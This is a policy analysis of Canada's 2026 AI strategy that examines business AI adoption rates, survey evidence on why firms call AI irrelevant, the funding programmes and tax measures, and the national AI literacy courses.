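Businesses with 5 to 99 employees, taken together, are less likely to use AI than smaller or larger ones. In spring 2026, 19.9 percent of businesses with 1 to 4 employees used AI, as did 27.8 percent of those with 100 or more. Both rates are above the national rate of 19.2 percent, so the combined rate for businesses with 5 to 99 employees must be below it.

Most of the difference between the smallest and largest firms comes from how many of them think AI has anything to do with their business:

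| Employees | Used AI | Called AI not relevant | Users as a share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 19.9% | 41.4% | 34% |
| 100 or more | 27.8% | 21.3% | 35% |
| All businesses | 19.2% | 40.0% | 32% |

The last column assumes that no firm using AI also called it irrelevant. Among firms that don't consider AI irrelevant, a business with three employees is about as likely to use it as one with three hundred. This is surprising because the strategy is based on the idea that small firms lack the money and expertise of large ones.

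Perceived irrelevance doesn't explain the dip in adoption among businesses with 20 to 99 employees. They call AI irrelevant less often (34.3 percent) than the smallest businesses do, and they are more likely than firms with 5 to 19 employees to name cost as a barrier (15.1 against 9.8 percent). One possible explanation is that an owner with two employees can start using a chatbot immediately and a large company has specialists to install something better, while a firm of forty has software and routines to change but no staff assigned to change them. *AI in Canada* (Hall, 2026), an analysis for TD Economics, argues that lasting gains require investment in data, systems, skills and reorganization. This is probably hardest for firms of that size. The strategy treats all SMEs as one group, so it offers these firms nothing specific.

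Location matters more than size to whether a business uses AI. In spring 2026, 21.0 percent of urban businesses and 9.9 percent of rural ones used it. The rural rate lagged the urban rate by about a year and a half, partly because so many rural businesses are farms. These rates and the national average imply that about 16 percent of businesses are rural. Raising rural adoption to the urban rate would therefore add less than two points to the national rate. But if rural adoption stayed at 9.9 percent, urban adoption would have to reach about 70 percent for the country to meet its 60 percent target.

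Younger firms use AI more. The rate was 25.0 percent among businesses 3 to 10 years old and 15.0 percent among those over 20. As new firms replace old ones, adoption should therefore rise slowly without any government programme. This turnover won't help much at the moment, because Business Data Lab counts seven consecutive quarters in which more businesses closed than opened.

### What "not relevant" means

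The government's explanation for low AI adoption depends on what firms meant by one survey answer. In summer 2025, Statistics Canada asked businesses why they had no plans to use AI, and 78.1 percent said it was not relevant to their goods or services. In its strategy, the government says these firms "do not see" the benefits, which it calls a "translation problem". That wording suggests the firms may be missing something, but their answer was a judgement about their own business.

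One objection is that firms could have said directly that they didn't know enough about AI. The same list of reasons included "Lack of knowledge on the capabilities of AI", and only 11.3 percent chose it. In the latest round, in summer 2026, 9.9 percent did, according to Investment Executive's *Businesses cheery ahead of trade spat*.

But the form's layout weakens this objection. On Statistics Canada's 2026 questionnaire, the word "OR" separates "not relevant" from the other reasons, as it does "don't know". Respondents are apparently meant to choose either irrelevance or one or more of the other reasons, so an owner who thinks AI is irrelevant because he knows little about it can't report both. If the 2025 form had the same layout, the 11.3 percent of firms that named lack of knowledge all came from the 21.9 percent that did not choose irrelevance, and made up about half of that group. The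 same problem affects Geist's point that firms named irrelevance almost ten times as often as privacy and security. On the same assumption, more than a third of the firms that could have named privacy and security did so.

The Bank of Canada's survey let leaders choose several reasons, and the result was similar. Chawla and Arnburg report that most firms with no plans to use AI said it was not useful to them. Fewer said that they lacked skilled staff or that AI would not work with their existing hardware or software. But fewer than 100 firms answered, and the list of reasons did not include not knowing what AI can do. Neither survey shows whether owners who rejected AI had looked into it first.

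Employees' use of AI gives some support to taking owners at their word. Employees have no software budget to protect, yet their use follows the same pattern across industries. HRD Canada's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year* reports that 52 percent of workers in professional, scientific and technical services had used generative AI at work in the previous 12 months, compared with 9 percent in retail, 6 percent in agriculture and 5 percent in accommodation and food services. Friesen (2026) notes in *StatCan's first AI workforce survey finds AI still has to prove its place* that 56 percent of the workers who did not use it said it did not apply to their jobs. Employees could be wrong about this for the same reason as owners, but it would be odd if people in so many different positions had all overlooked a major use for AI.

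Some evidence also supports the government's reading. In spring 2025, Statistics Canada asked businesses how important investment in AI was to their operations. It was very important to 8.3 percent and somewhat important to 20.1 percent, but only 12.2 percent were using AI in production or services. At least 16 percent therefore thought AI mattered to them but were not using it in this way. "Translation problem" seems the right description for these firms, and they are probably the easiest to persuade to adopt AI.

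It is less clear whether the remaining firms are changing their minds. The share of businesses that had no plans to use AI and called it irrelevant fell by ten percentage points between the summers of 2025 and 2026. But 41.2 percent of all businesses called AI investment "not relevant" in spring 2025, and a year later 40.0 percent called AI itself irrelevant when asked about barriers. These figures are only roughly comparable because the questions differ, but they show little change. Even a real fall wouldn't prove that owners had been mistaken before, because AI improved a great deal over that year and may have become useful to, say, a builder who had no use for it in 2025.

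Some of those who answered "not relevant" probably meant that AI was not worth the trouble. Firms could say that AI was too expensive or too immature, but not that it would save them too little time to be a priority. That view is reasonable, since only 23 percent of firms already using AI have seen their costs go down, according to a Deloitte survey covered in Global News' *'Not a magic wand'* (2026). Firms can also gain through better work or more sales, but there is still little proof of savings for owners who are waiting for it.

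This answer can also be true of a firm that would benefit from AI, such as a roofer who could use it only for his bookkeeping. If a government adviser persuades him to try it, the adviser has succeeded, but the roofer may still answer no to the question used to measure progress towards the target.

The government is probably right about a sizeable minority of the 78 percent and has no evidence about the rest. It could find out by showing randomly chosen owners in one trade the tools that similar firms use, then checking months later how many are still using one. The Business Development Bank of Canada started something close to this in November 2026, when it launched programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses (McIntyre, 2026, *BDC launches programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses*). The bank's survey found that 69 percent of small and medium-sized businesses rarely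 or never use AI. If the bank publishes how many firms in its tests stop using the tools, that will be better evidence of whether AI is relevant to small businesses than any questionnaire has produced.

### The barriers that firms name

In spring 2026 Statistics Canada asked all businesses, including those already using AI, what limited their use of it. The main answers, in Statistics Canada's release, were:

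- AI is not relevant to the business: 40.0 percent;
- no barriers: 23.0 percent;
- cybersecurity or privacy concerns: 13.4 percent;
- cost: 10.6 percent.

More businesses reported no barriers to AI than used it, so at least 4 percent of businesses didn't use AI despite reporting no barriers. The barriers that policy can most easily address affect fairly few firms. Adoption would rise to 43 percent if the government removed the privacy, cybersecurity and cost barriers, assuming that every business naming one of them was a non-user and that none named more than one. The true effect would be much smaller, since many of the firms that name barriers already use AI.

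The heaviest users of AI report the most barriers. In information and cultural industries, where adoption is highest, 30.9 percent of businesses cited cybersecurity or privacy, 23.6 percent cost, 21.9 percent regulation and 20.9 percent a lack of skilled workers. Large firms use AI more than the smallest ones do, and 30.0 percent of them cited cybersecurity or privacy, compared with 11.6 percent of businesses with 1 to 4 employees. Companies that have never tried to connect AI to their customer records have had no reason to consider where the data would be sent.

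Cheaper financing or better security would probably help firms that already use AI to use it more. That may be worth more to the economy than another light user, but it would not raise the adoption rate. Health care is a partial exception. In that sector, 26.4 percent of businesses cited cybersecurity or privacy and 17.6 percent cited regulation, and a clinic holding patient files could plausibly avoid AI altogether for those reasons.

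### How one farm came to use it

The strategy includes an example of a small firm that found a use for AI. Jonathan Adams grows grain outside Yorkton, Saskatchewan, with his parents and brother. The family used to waste fertilizer on saline patches where little grew. Croptimistic, a Saskatoon company, built a map that divides the farm into ten zones by soil, water and topography. Adams puts more fertilizer on the productive zones and less on the saline ones, and the family has farmed from such a map for a decade.

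The translation succeeded because it addressed a problem the family already had and was paying for every year. Croptimistic did the technical work, so the farm needed no data specialist. The map also helped with a decision the family already had to make about how much fertilizer to spread. An owner who hears only that AI will transform agriculture doesn't learn which problem it would solve, who would do the technical work, or how it would fit into the farm's existing work.

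Whether AI is worth buying still depends on the size of the farm. In a hypothetical example, such a system costs $5,000 a year in fees and the owner's time and cuts fertilizer use by 5 percent. A farm that spends $200,000 a year on fertilizer saves $10,000 and comes out $5,000 ahead. A farm that spends $40,000 saves $2,000 and loses $3,000. If the owner of the smaller farm says AI is not relevant to his business, the reason is the cost rather than a lack of understanding, so a cheaper product would change his answer but a course in AI would not.

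The example is weak evidence that AI pays. The government gives no figures for the fertilizer saved. Adams says the family meets its yield goal every year, but also that they keep trying new things, so it is unknown how much the map contributes.

Whether the farm would count towards the 60 percent is also doubtful. Statistics Canada surveys only businesses with employees, and a family of four may not have any. The government presents the map as a story about AI but calls it "data-driven" and doesn't explain what the AI in it does. A farmer filling in the survey might well not think to mention a soil map he has had for ten years.

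Some farms that use AI may be missing from the count. Only 4.5 percent of agricultural businesses reported using AI, while the government reports that by 2025 more than 80 percent of the largest farms and three-quarters of mid-sized ones were using at least one digital agriculture tool or planning to. Many of these tools contain no AI, but the gap is very large. Farms also tend to get AI inside machines. In spring 2025, 6.9 percent of agricultural businesses planned to adopt AI hardware and 3.2 percent AI software, whereas among all businesses, plans to adopt software were three times as common as plans to adopt hardware. A farmer who buys a sprayer that recognizes weeds may not report it as AI.

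### Laws and a label to build trust

The government's other remedy is aimed at distrust. By 18 June 2026 it had put two bills before Parliament, but neither was law yet. Bill C-36 deals with privacy, where the government had promised a fundamental right to privacy, stronger protection for children's information and more control for people over their own data. Bill C-34 deals with online safety, where it had promised legal tools against deepfakes and safer interactions with chatbots.

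Privacy and online safety laws may be worth passing to protect people, but they would probably have little effect on business adoption. A privacy law protects customers from businesses, whereas a business that reports a privacy concern about AI may be worried that a supplier will leak its clients' files, or that it will break the law without knowing it. Clearer rules would help with the second worry, but they would also bring new duties, and health and information businesses already name regulation as a barrier more often than others do. An online safety law has even less to do with a wholesaler's decision about forecasting software. It could matter indirectly if customers who felt safer with AI stopped objecting to businesses that use it, but Statistics Canada's list of reasons for not using AI doesn't include customers' objections, so nobody knows how many firms are worried about them.

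The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification is closer to what a small firm needs. It is meant to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products, and an owner without technical staff has no good way to check a vendor's security. The government's commitment is a single sentence, with no start date, criteria or certifying body. If certification is expensive, it could also favour large foreign vendors over the small Canadian ones the government wants to support. A bakery owner could use the label to choose a safe product, but she would still have to work out how to use it in her business.

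## The money for firms

The two largest sources of money for firms that want to use AI are LIFT, a financing programme, and the expanded Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, each worth $500 million. Together they come to less than $2,000 for each additional firm that must start using AI for Canada to reach 60 percent. The federal government also offers tax relief, cheaper computing power and a planned online assessment tool. More than half of the new money in the strategy goes to companies that build AI.

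### LIFT

The Business Development Bank of Canada, a federally owned bank for small businesses, runs LIFT, which offers SMEs financing to bring AI tools into their operations. The Logic reports that the program is meant to move businesses beyond experiments and side projects by identifying specific problems that AI can help with. This partly answers Wang's objection that cheap financing does nothing for a firm that sees no use for AI.

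Financing helps a firm that lacks the cash for a worthwhile project, but it can't make a poor project worthwhile. The smaller farm in the fertilizer example would lose $3,000 a year on an AI system, and more if it also paid interest. The Government of Canada's strategy includes no interest rate, typical loan size or target for the number of firms LIFT should reach. The bank's clearest step since the launch came in November 2026, when it started a set of programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses.

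### The regional initiative

The Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative started in 2024 with $200 million. The strategy adds $500 million over five years, for a total of $700 million, which seven regional development agencies hand out. ISED's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the federal industry department's page on the programme, lists three kinds of support:

- helping SMEs and non-profit organizations adopt AI;
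- helping Canadian AI companies bring products to market and grow;
- paying regional organizations, such as business incubators, to advise both groups.

Only the first is directly about adoption, and the department doesn't set aside a share for it, so ordinary firms will get at most the full $500 million.

According to The Logic, firms can get repayable funding of $125,000 to $5 million, depending on the province and the project. Some agencies also give smaller amounts that firms don't have to repay. Entrevestor's *Feds Hand Out $8.5M for AI* reports that a Fredericton company received $49,500 in the first round to bring in expertise on integrating AI. The repayable funding is interest-free, according to PrairiesCan's *Government of Canada announces support for artificial intelligence innovation and commercialization* (2026). A firm that repaid $125,000 in five equal yearly instalments would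 save $22,500 compared with borrowing at 6 percent interest on the same schedule.

The $125,000 minimum is a bigger obstacle for small firms than the repayments. About nine in ten Canadian businesses have fewer than 20 employees, and few of those have an AI project that needs that much. A dental office that wants software to read X-rays, for example, needs far less.

The government announced the $500 million again on 13 October 2026 (Blake, *Feds Add $500 Million CAD to AI Funding*, 2026). Nine days later, Eleanor Olszewski, the minister responsible for the Prairie agency, announced the expansion in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba (PrairiesCan, *Government of Canada expands support for artificial intelligence adoption and commercialization*, 2026). The government did not say how much of the money would go to those provinces (EconoTimes, *Canada Opens Prairie Access to Expanded C$700 Million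 AI Program*, 2026). Firms can apply until 2030, and the agencies consider, among other things, how much computing power a project needs (Cole, *PrairiesCan minister says new regional funding shows Canada’s commitment to AI*, 2026). Applications had been open for only about six weeks by early December, so the expansion can't yet have had much effect on adoption.

### Computing power

The largest single sum in the strategy is $700 million to expand the Compute Access Fund, which helps SMEs buy computing power. The fund began with up to $300 million for SMEs, as part of a $2 billion programme that Ottawa launched in December 2024 (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). It was a way to meet businesses' immediate needs while the country built more data centres, according to BetaKit's *Federal government outlines $2 billion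 in AI compute spending commitment*. The same programme had a separate $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge, which supports data centres.

KPMG lists the expanded fund first among the measures for private companies and SMEs, but few ordinary firms will need it. A company that trains its own model has to rent specialized processors by the hour, which can be very expensive. A roofer who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot doesn't have to rent them, because the chatbot's supplier pays for the processing. The government puts the $700 million in its chapter on scaling up Canadian AI companies and describes the problem as SMEs having to "train, test, and deploy their models" on foreign cloud platforms.

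Ordinary firms could still benefit indirectly if cheaper computing led to better or cheaper Canadian products. This benefit would take years, and it would do little for adoption if firms could already buy similar foreign products.

### Tax relief

The government also points firms to two tax measures that predate the strategy. One is the scientific research and experimental development (SR&ED) credit, which rewards companies for trying to solve technical problems without known solutions. A manufacturer that develops its own system for spotting defects might qualify, but one that buys a ready-made system generally would not. The 2025 budget raised the limit on spending that can earn the credit's enhanced rate, according to PwC's *2025 Federal Budget analysis* (2025).

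The other is the Productivity Super-Deduction, also from the 2025 budget. McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget Commentary 2025* (2025) describes it as a group of tax incentives. They mainly let firms deduct the cost of an investment from taxable income sooner. They cover machinery, equipment and digital tools, including AI, according to KPMG's *Canadian federal budget 2025* (2025). KPMG's *Canada Enacts 2025 Budget Measures* (2026) reports that Parliament had passed the write-offs by late March 2026.

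In September 2026 Carney announced a much broader version, the Productivity Mega Deduction. It raises the share of business assets that firms can write off immediately from about 15 percent to more than 65 percent. Eligible assets include software, computer equipment and patents (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney introduces new Productivity Mega Deduction*, 2026). The government is also making immediate write-offs permanent. It expects the effective tax rate on new business investment to fall from about 13 percent to 6.4 percent.

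A small firm buying AI gains very little from deducting the whole cost at once. Suppose a shop spends $20,000 on computers and software and pays tax at 12 percent. Deducting the full cost immediately saves it $2,400 in tax that year, the same total it would save at $600 a year if it had to spread the cost evenly over four years. The only gain is getting the money sooner, which at 5 percent interest is worth about $166, less than 1 percent of the price. A business that rents its software by the month gains even less, since it can normally deduct the fees as it pays them.

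The deduction could matter much more to large companies. Zhang wanted better tax treatment for firms that rebuild their systems around AI, and the Mega Deduction provides some of it. A railway that pays tax at 26 percent and spends $200 million on computers, software and sensors would gain about $3.6 million from the same change in timing. If the railway already used AI, the adoption rate would not change.

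### The assessment tool and the health mission

The government also plans an online AI Literacy and Adoption Assessment tool. Business owners would use it to check whether their firm is ready for AI, find practical uses, see the likely effects and be directed to federal programmes. Of all the measures, this one comes closest to addressing the 40 percent of businesses that call AI irrelevant. The strategy doesn't include a budget or launch date for the tool. The tool's description also doesn't mention the list of suitable products and vetted vendors that Wang recommends, so an owner could finish with a list of possible uses and still not know what to buy.

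The $200 million health mission will bring researchers, AI companies and governments together to widen access to primary care, shorten emergency waits and reduce doctors' paperwork. The government cites CHARTWatch, an AI system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff when someone is likely to get worse. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital turned it on. A result like that could more than justify the money, but a survey of businesses would count the hospital at most once.

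### What the November budget changed

The federal budget of 5 November 2026 did more for investment in general than for AI adoption. Its main business measure was the Mega Deduction, a term Deloitte counted more than 70 times in the document. The budget also changed the SR&ED credit, according to *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026* (Kervin, 2026).

The new Canada Growth Incentive gives tax breaks to technology entrepreneurs and investors, who had asked for a response to an American programme (McIntyre, 2026, *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*). In the strategy, the government promised to explore ways to encourage people to reinvest gains from successful technology companies in new AI start-ups, and this incentive looks like the result. It may help Canada build AI companies, but it gives a restaurant or trucking firm no reason to use those companies'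 products.

The government also plans to spend $1 billion on AI in its own departments and services (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). That is twice what it is adding to the regional initiative. Some of it may go to Canadian AI companies, since the government wants to be an early customer for them, but federal departments are not businesses, so buying AI for them won't raise the business adoption rate.

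According to a heading in the economic overview of Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), AI investment and adoption "are accelerating". The chapters on investment and competitiveness have headings for the Mega Deduction, innovation and regional support for businesses, but none for AI adoption by firms, so the budget doesn't seem to have changed the main adoption programmes much.

Carmichael (2026), in *The Liberals’ budget won’t help all businesses—and that’s a good thing*, approves of the government's choice to put economic growth ahead of the small-business lobby. That choice may well be good economic policy, but it works against the adoption target, which Ottawa can reach only if hundreds of thousands of small firms adopt AI.

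### What makes up the $2.3 billion

On launch day, a government spokesperson put the "new and expanded funding" in the strategy at $2.3 billion, according to FIPA's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close adoption gap*. Adding the strategy's new commitments gives $2.36 billion, if LIFT and money from earlier budgets are left out:

| Commitment | $ million | Who benefits most directly |
|---|---|---|
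| Compute Access Fund | 700 | Firms that build AI |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | 500 | Firms that use AI and firms that build it |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | Firms that build AI |
| First health mission | 200 | Patients, hospitals and AI companies |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | 130 | New AI companies |
| Health Sector Data Space | 100 | Health researchers |
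| VITAL, a hospital data platform | 100 | Health researchers and hospitals |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | The public |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 | Artists and other creators |
| CanCode | 30 | Schoolchildren and teachers |
| **Total** | **2,360** | |

This is almost certainly how the government reached "more than $2.3 billion". DLA Piper (2026) appears to treat the two health-data projects as part of the $200 million health mission, but that would make the total only $2.16 billion. Adding LIFT's $500 million gives $2.86 billion, which also fits the $2.9 billion in iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The government probably left LIFT out because the development bank expects borrowers to repay the money.

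The strategy adds $1.25 billion, or 53 percent of the total, to three existing programmes: the regional initiative, the Compute Access Fund and the safety institute. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* describes this money as top-ups. About $850 million is for new initiatives: the growth fund, the health mission, the Health Sector Data Space and the creative programme.

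The split between AI users and builders is more lopsided. The money for builders, through the Compute Access Fund, the growth fund and the institutes' commercialization programmes, totals $1.33 billion, or 56 percent. The regional initiative is 21 percent, and AI companies will get some of that too. Including LIFT raises the total to $2.86 billion, but the two adoption funds still make up only 35 percent of it.

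This division is slightly oversimplified, because the government also expects the institutes to write "sector-specific deployment playbooks" and give industry technical help. Both could be useful to ordinary firms, especially if the playbooks resemble Singapore's industry roadmaps. But the strategy doesn't show how much of the $130 million will pay for them.

### Less than $2,000 a firm

The 40.8 points still needed to reach 60 percent amount to about 530,000 of Canada's 1.3 million small and medium-sized employers.

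Dividing the regional expansion by that number gives about $940 per firm. Adding LIFT doubles it to about $1,900. Even if the whole Compute Access Fund expansion counted as adoption money, the figure would be only $3,200. At an assumed $30 per person per month, $1,900 would pay for a chatbot for five employees for about a year. It wouldn't pay for much training or reorganization, and firms have to repay much of the money.

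The agencies will give much larger sums to far fewer firms than they would under an equal split. The next table shows how many firms the $500 million regional expansion could support at different average amounts, and how much the national adoption rate would rise if every recipient were an ordinary firm that would not otherwise have used AI.

| Average per recipient | Based on | Recipients | Rise in national rate |
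|---|---|---|---|
| $49,500 | The Fredericton grant | 10,100 | 0.8 points |
| $125,000 | The minimum repayable amount | 4,000 | 0.3 points |
| $212,500 | Average for 40 Atlantic projects | 2,350 | 0.2 points |
| $950,000 | Average for 20 recipients in southern Ontario | 530 | 0.04 points |

The actual effect would be smaller because some recipients would have adopted AI anyway. If half would have, the agencies would spend twice the average amount per recipient for each additional adopter. That would be $99,000 if the average matched the Fredericton grant, or $250,000 if it matched the repayable minimum. Repayments would reduce the final cost to taxpayers, and the agencies could lend the money again.

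LIFT has similar limits. If its average loan were $50,000, it could finance 10,000 firms before it had to wait for repayments. On generous assumptions, the two funds together could directly raise adoption by about 1.5 of the 41 percentage points still needed.

The programmes can still be worth funding. Adoption has been rising by six or seven percentage points a year, mostly without federal support, and the government doesn't have to pay for every new user. A well-chosen project might also persuade other firms to adopt AI. If a machine shop cuts its scrap rate with an AI camera, nearby shops may hear about it and buy one. An AI company that gets $1 million to bring a product to market could sell it to hundreds of customers. But these effects are hard to measure, and they would have to be very large for the funds to account for much of the rise to 60 percent.

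### What earlier programmes achieved

In the first round of the regional initiative, 20 recipients in southern Ontario shared more than $19 million, according to the Government of Canada (2025). Two of them are companies that build AI. A.I. VALI, a Toronto company that sells AI tools for health care, received $1 million to expand into new markets. Applied Brain Research, based in Waterloo, received $1.5 million to develop a low-power chip and its software. Canadian Government Executive reports another announcement of nearly $16.5 million for 13 recipients in the Toronto area, an average of about $1.3 million each. These are large investments in a few organizations.

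The agency in Atlantic Canada has spread its money more widely, putting $8.5 million into 40 projects in fields such as fish processing, manufacturing and education through the regional initiative and a second programme (BetaKit's *Ottawa puts $8.5 million behind 40 Atlantic Canadian AI projects*). The largest amount, just over $1.8 million, went to the Université de Moncton to encourage small and medium-sized firms to adopt AI. If the university helps several hundred firms do so, the money will raise the adoption rate far more than the same sum spent on one AI company.

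When Cole asked about the first round, Olszewski said it had supported a wide variety of businesses and named two. Ground Truth Ag, in Saskatchewan, uses AI to evaluate grain. Samdesk, an Edmonton company, detects and tracks crises, and she said the money had helped it expand in the United States and elsewhere. Samdesk's expansion is a good result for a programme that supports AI companies, but it is not evidence that the programme gets other firms to use AI.

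The first round can't explain much of the recent growth in adoption either. The rate rose from 6.1 percent in spring 2024 to 19.2 percent in spring 2026, an increase of about 170,000 firms. Even if the agencies had spent all $200 million by then, in grants as small as the one in Fredericton, they would have reached about 4,000 firms.

Ottawa has tried a much larger adoption programme before. The Canada Digital Adoption Program opened in March 2022 with $4 billion over four years and aimed to help up to 160,000 small and medium-sized businesses. Small firms that dealt directly with consumers could get up to $2,400 to start or improve online sales. Others could get up to $15,000 towards a technology plan from an approved adviser, then borrow up to $100,000 interest-free from the development bank to carry it out. The government stopped accepting applications for the $15,000 grant in February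 2024.

That programme had a budget of $25,000 for each business it hoped to help, about 13 times what the two AI funds have for each firm still needed to reach the target. It also started with advice, as Wang thinks AI programmes should. Its weakness was that the grant paid for a plan, and an adviser could earn the fee even if the client never bought the technology. A count of completed plans would therefore be a poor measure of adoption. The AI assessment tool could have the same problem if the government judges it by how many owners finish the questionnaire.

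A small British trial gives better evidence of what a subsidy can do, because it chose recipients by lottery. In 2009 and 2010, the innovation foundation Nesta offered 150 vouchers, called Creative Credits, to small and medium-sized firms in the Manchester area. Each voucher was worth £4,000 towards a project with a creative business, such as a design or software company, and the firm had to add at least £1,000 of its own. More firms applied than Nesta could fund, so it picked the winners at random and compared them with the losers.

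Winning a voucher made a firm at least 84 percent more likely to go ahead with a project with a creative business it had not worked with before. Six months after their projects, the winners had introduced more new products and processes, and increased their sales faster, than the firms without vouchers. After a year, Nesta no longer found a significant difference in innovation or sales between the two groups.

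The trial was small, and its vouchers paid for creative services rather than AI, so the effects may differ in size for AI. Still, it suggests that a modest subsidy can get firms to buy something they otherwise would not have, and that the purchase may not change the business for long. Buying AI with a subsidy would be enough to count toward the 60 percent target in the short run, but a firm that stopped using AI after the subsidized project would soon drop out of the count.

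### Too many aims

Critics of the funding disagree about what the government should have done instead. Geist describes the money as "sprinkled across the economy". Patrick Searle, who heads the Council of Canadian Innovators, warned BetaKit before the launch that the strategy might take on too much. He wanted the government to concentrate on helping Canadian AI companies compete globally. Shelby Austin, who runs the Canadian company Arteria AI, would rather the government "let the market decide who's going to be successful".

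Searle's advice would probably be better for the AI industry but worse for the adoption target, because it would move even more money from users to builders. Austin's advice is harder to argue against, because ready-made AI tools are cheap and easy to buy, adoption was growing quickly before the strategy, and a firm that expects to profit from AI has a good reason to pay for it. The case for public money is strongest where the market works poorly, such as in providing impartial advice to an owner who can't tell a useful product from a useless one.

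The government has answered such doubts by saying that many firms need "hands‑on support, practical advice, and sector-specific expertise" as well as financing. It has also promised to review its innovation programmes and make them fit together better. Olszewski told Cole that the regional top-up responded to businesses' sustained desire for support, but she would not speculate on whether the programme was sustainable in the long term. Demand is weak evidence that a subsidy works, since firms will apply for interest-free money even for projects they had already planned.

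The government's diagnosis of a "translation problem" supports the cheaper measures. About 520,000 employers call AI irrelevant to their business. If a good assessment tool, backed by advisers, led one in 50 of them to adopt AI and keep using it, that would add about 10,400 adopters, slightly more than the whole $500 million regional expansion could support with grants the size of the one in Fredericton.

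## The training of students, workers and managers

Most of the AI training the federal government has announced is for students and teachers, although owners and managers decide whether a business uses AI. The government justifies the training by citing the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey, in which Canada ranks low for AI literacy and trust in AI. The survey shows that few Canadians have had any AI training, but it is much weaker evidence that the lack of training keeps businesses from using AI.

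### What the rankings measure

The rankings come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, which funded the work with KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people online, including 1,025 in Canada, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents came from survey panels and were matched to each country's adult population by age, gender and region, though the match was incomplete in some countries.

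Twenty-four percent of Canadians surveyed had received some AI training, compared with 39 percent across all countries, according to KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025). Thirty-eight percent reported moderate or high knowledge of AI (52 percent across all countries), and 47 percent thought they could use it effectively (60 percent). Canada ranked 44th of the 47 countries on training and literacy and 42nd on trust, with 34 percent of Canadians willing to trust AI. Seventeen of the countries are emerging economies, where people tend to report more training and trust, but Canada also ranked low among the 30 advanced economies, placing 28th on literacy and 25th on trust.

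Two of the three literacy measures depend on how people rate themselves. Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they felt informed about AI and whether they could choose a tool, use it and judge its answers, but did not test these skills. A country whose people are modest about their skills would therefore rank below an equally skilled but more confident one.

The training figure is more factual, though it counts anything from a university course to informal learning outside work. Canada's 24 percent ties it with Australia, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Sweden, and puts it ahead of Germany and Japan. With about 1,000 respondents per country, a gap of three points between two countries could easily be due to chance. Canada is one of many rich countries where about a quarter of people have had some AI training, so its rank of 44th is less alarming than it looks.

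The trust ranking has even less to do with business. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone who would not trust an AI system to diagnose an illness may be willing to let one sort invoices.

KPMG's Canadian chief executive, Benjie Thomas, says low AI literacy keeps Canadians from trusting the technology and is "a major barrier to adoption". In the survey, people with AI training do report more trust and more use, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that their correlations and statistical models do not establish cause. AI use could easily lead to training instead, because the survey counts training at work, and companies that already use AI have more reason to provide it.

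If public literacy were the main constraint on business adoption, countries with similar levels of training should have similar adoption rates. The table combines the survey's results with adoption rates from the European comparison, including the rough estimate for Canada.

| | People with any AI training | People who use AI at least every few months | Firms using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 34% | 57% | 42% |
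| Finland | 31% | 55% | 38% |
| Sweden | 24% | 49% | 35% |
| France | 24% | 51% | 18% |
| Canada | 24% | 50% | about 16% |
| Germany | 20% | 51% | 26% |

Denmark and Finland have the most training and the highest business adoption, which fits the government's theory. Sweden doesn't fit it, because Swedes have had no more training than Canadians and use AI about as often, yet Swedish firms are roughly twice as likely as Canadian firms to use it. Germans have had slightly less training than Canadians, and their firms are also more likely to use AI than Canadian firms. Six countries are too few to be conclusive, but something other than public literacy must explain much of the difference between them.

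### Three courses for $13 million

Solomon launched the National AI Literacy Initiative in Edmonton on 9 September 2026, and Amii is in charge of the training. The government is spending $13 million on the initiative, according to BetaKit's *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative* (2026). That is equal to less than 2 percent of the new money for the Compute Access Fund, even though the government calls low literacy and low trust the binding constraints on adoption. But online courses are cheap to copy, so a small budget can reach many people.

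Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) describes three free courses:

- Essentials for Students, a three-hour course for up to one million post-secondary students, which colleges and universities have been able to join since September;
- Essentials for Educators, for more than 50,000 schoolteachers, with a first chapter released in September and five more due during the fall;
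- Essentials for Canadians, for everyone else, starting through community organizations.

Divided among the students and teachers alone, the budget comes to about $12 a person.

According to Amii (2026), the public course was due to start on 4 December 2026. Amii planned to use feedback from the first groups to prepare a version open to everyone. Solomon said in BetaKit's *Minister says Canada’s national AI literacy training will go live next month* (2026) that the December launch was for "every single Canadian" and that the course would take 90 minutes. If Amii keeps to its plan, people without a participating organization nearby will have to wait for the open version.

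In its June strategy, the Government of Canada promised to double teacher training to "more than 3,000 educators", but by September the target was over 50,000. Amii's announcement gives no reason for the change, but the two figures probably count different things. The June promise was to train teachers with AI learning kits for their classrooms, while the September figure covers teachers Amii plans to reach through an online course by 2031. The old target had also become too easy, since by September Amii counted more than 6,600 teachers trained through professional development and about 2,370 using its kits.

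The figure of one million students builds on an existing programme. In October 2025 Amii (2025) brought together 29 colleges, polytechnics and universities with over 500,000 students, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and expected to reach 125,000 of those students a year. The strategy says that Amii "already trains" 125,000 a year, but that number was an estimate for a new programme. By September 2026 the group had grown to 61 institutions with more than 900,000 students. If the programme reaches a quarter of them each year, as Amii expected of the original group, its total will pass one million in early 2031.

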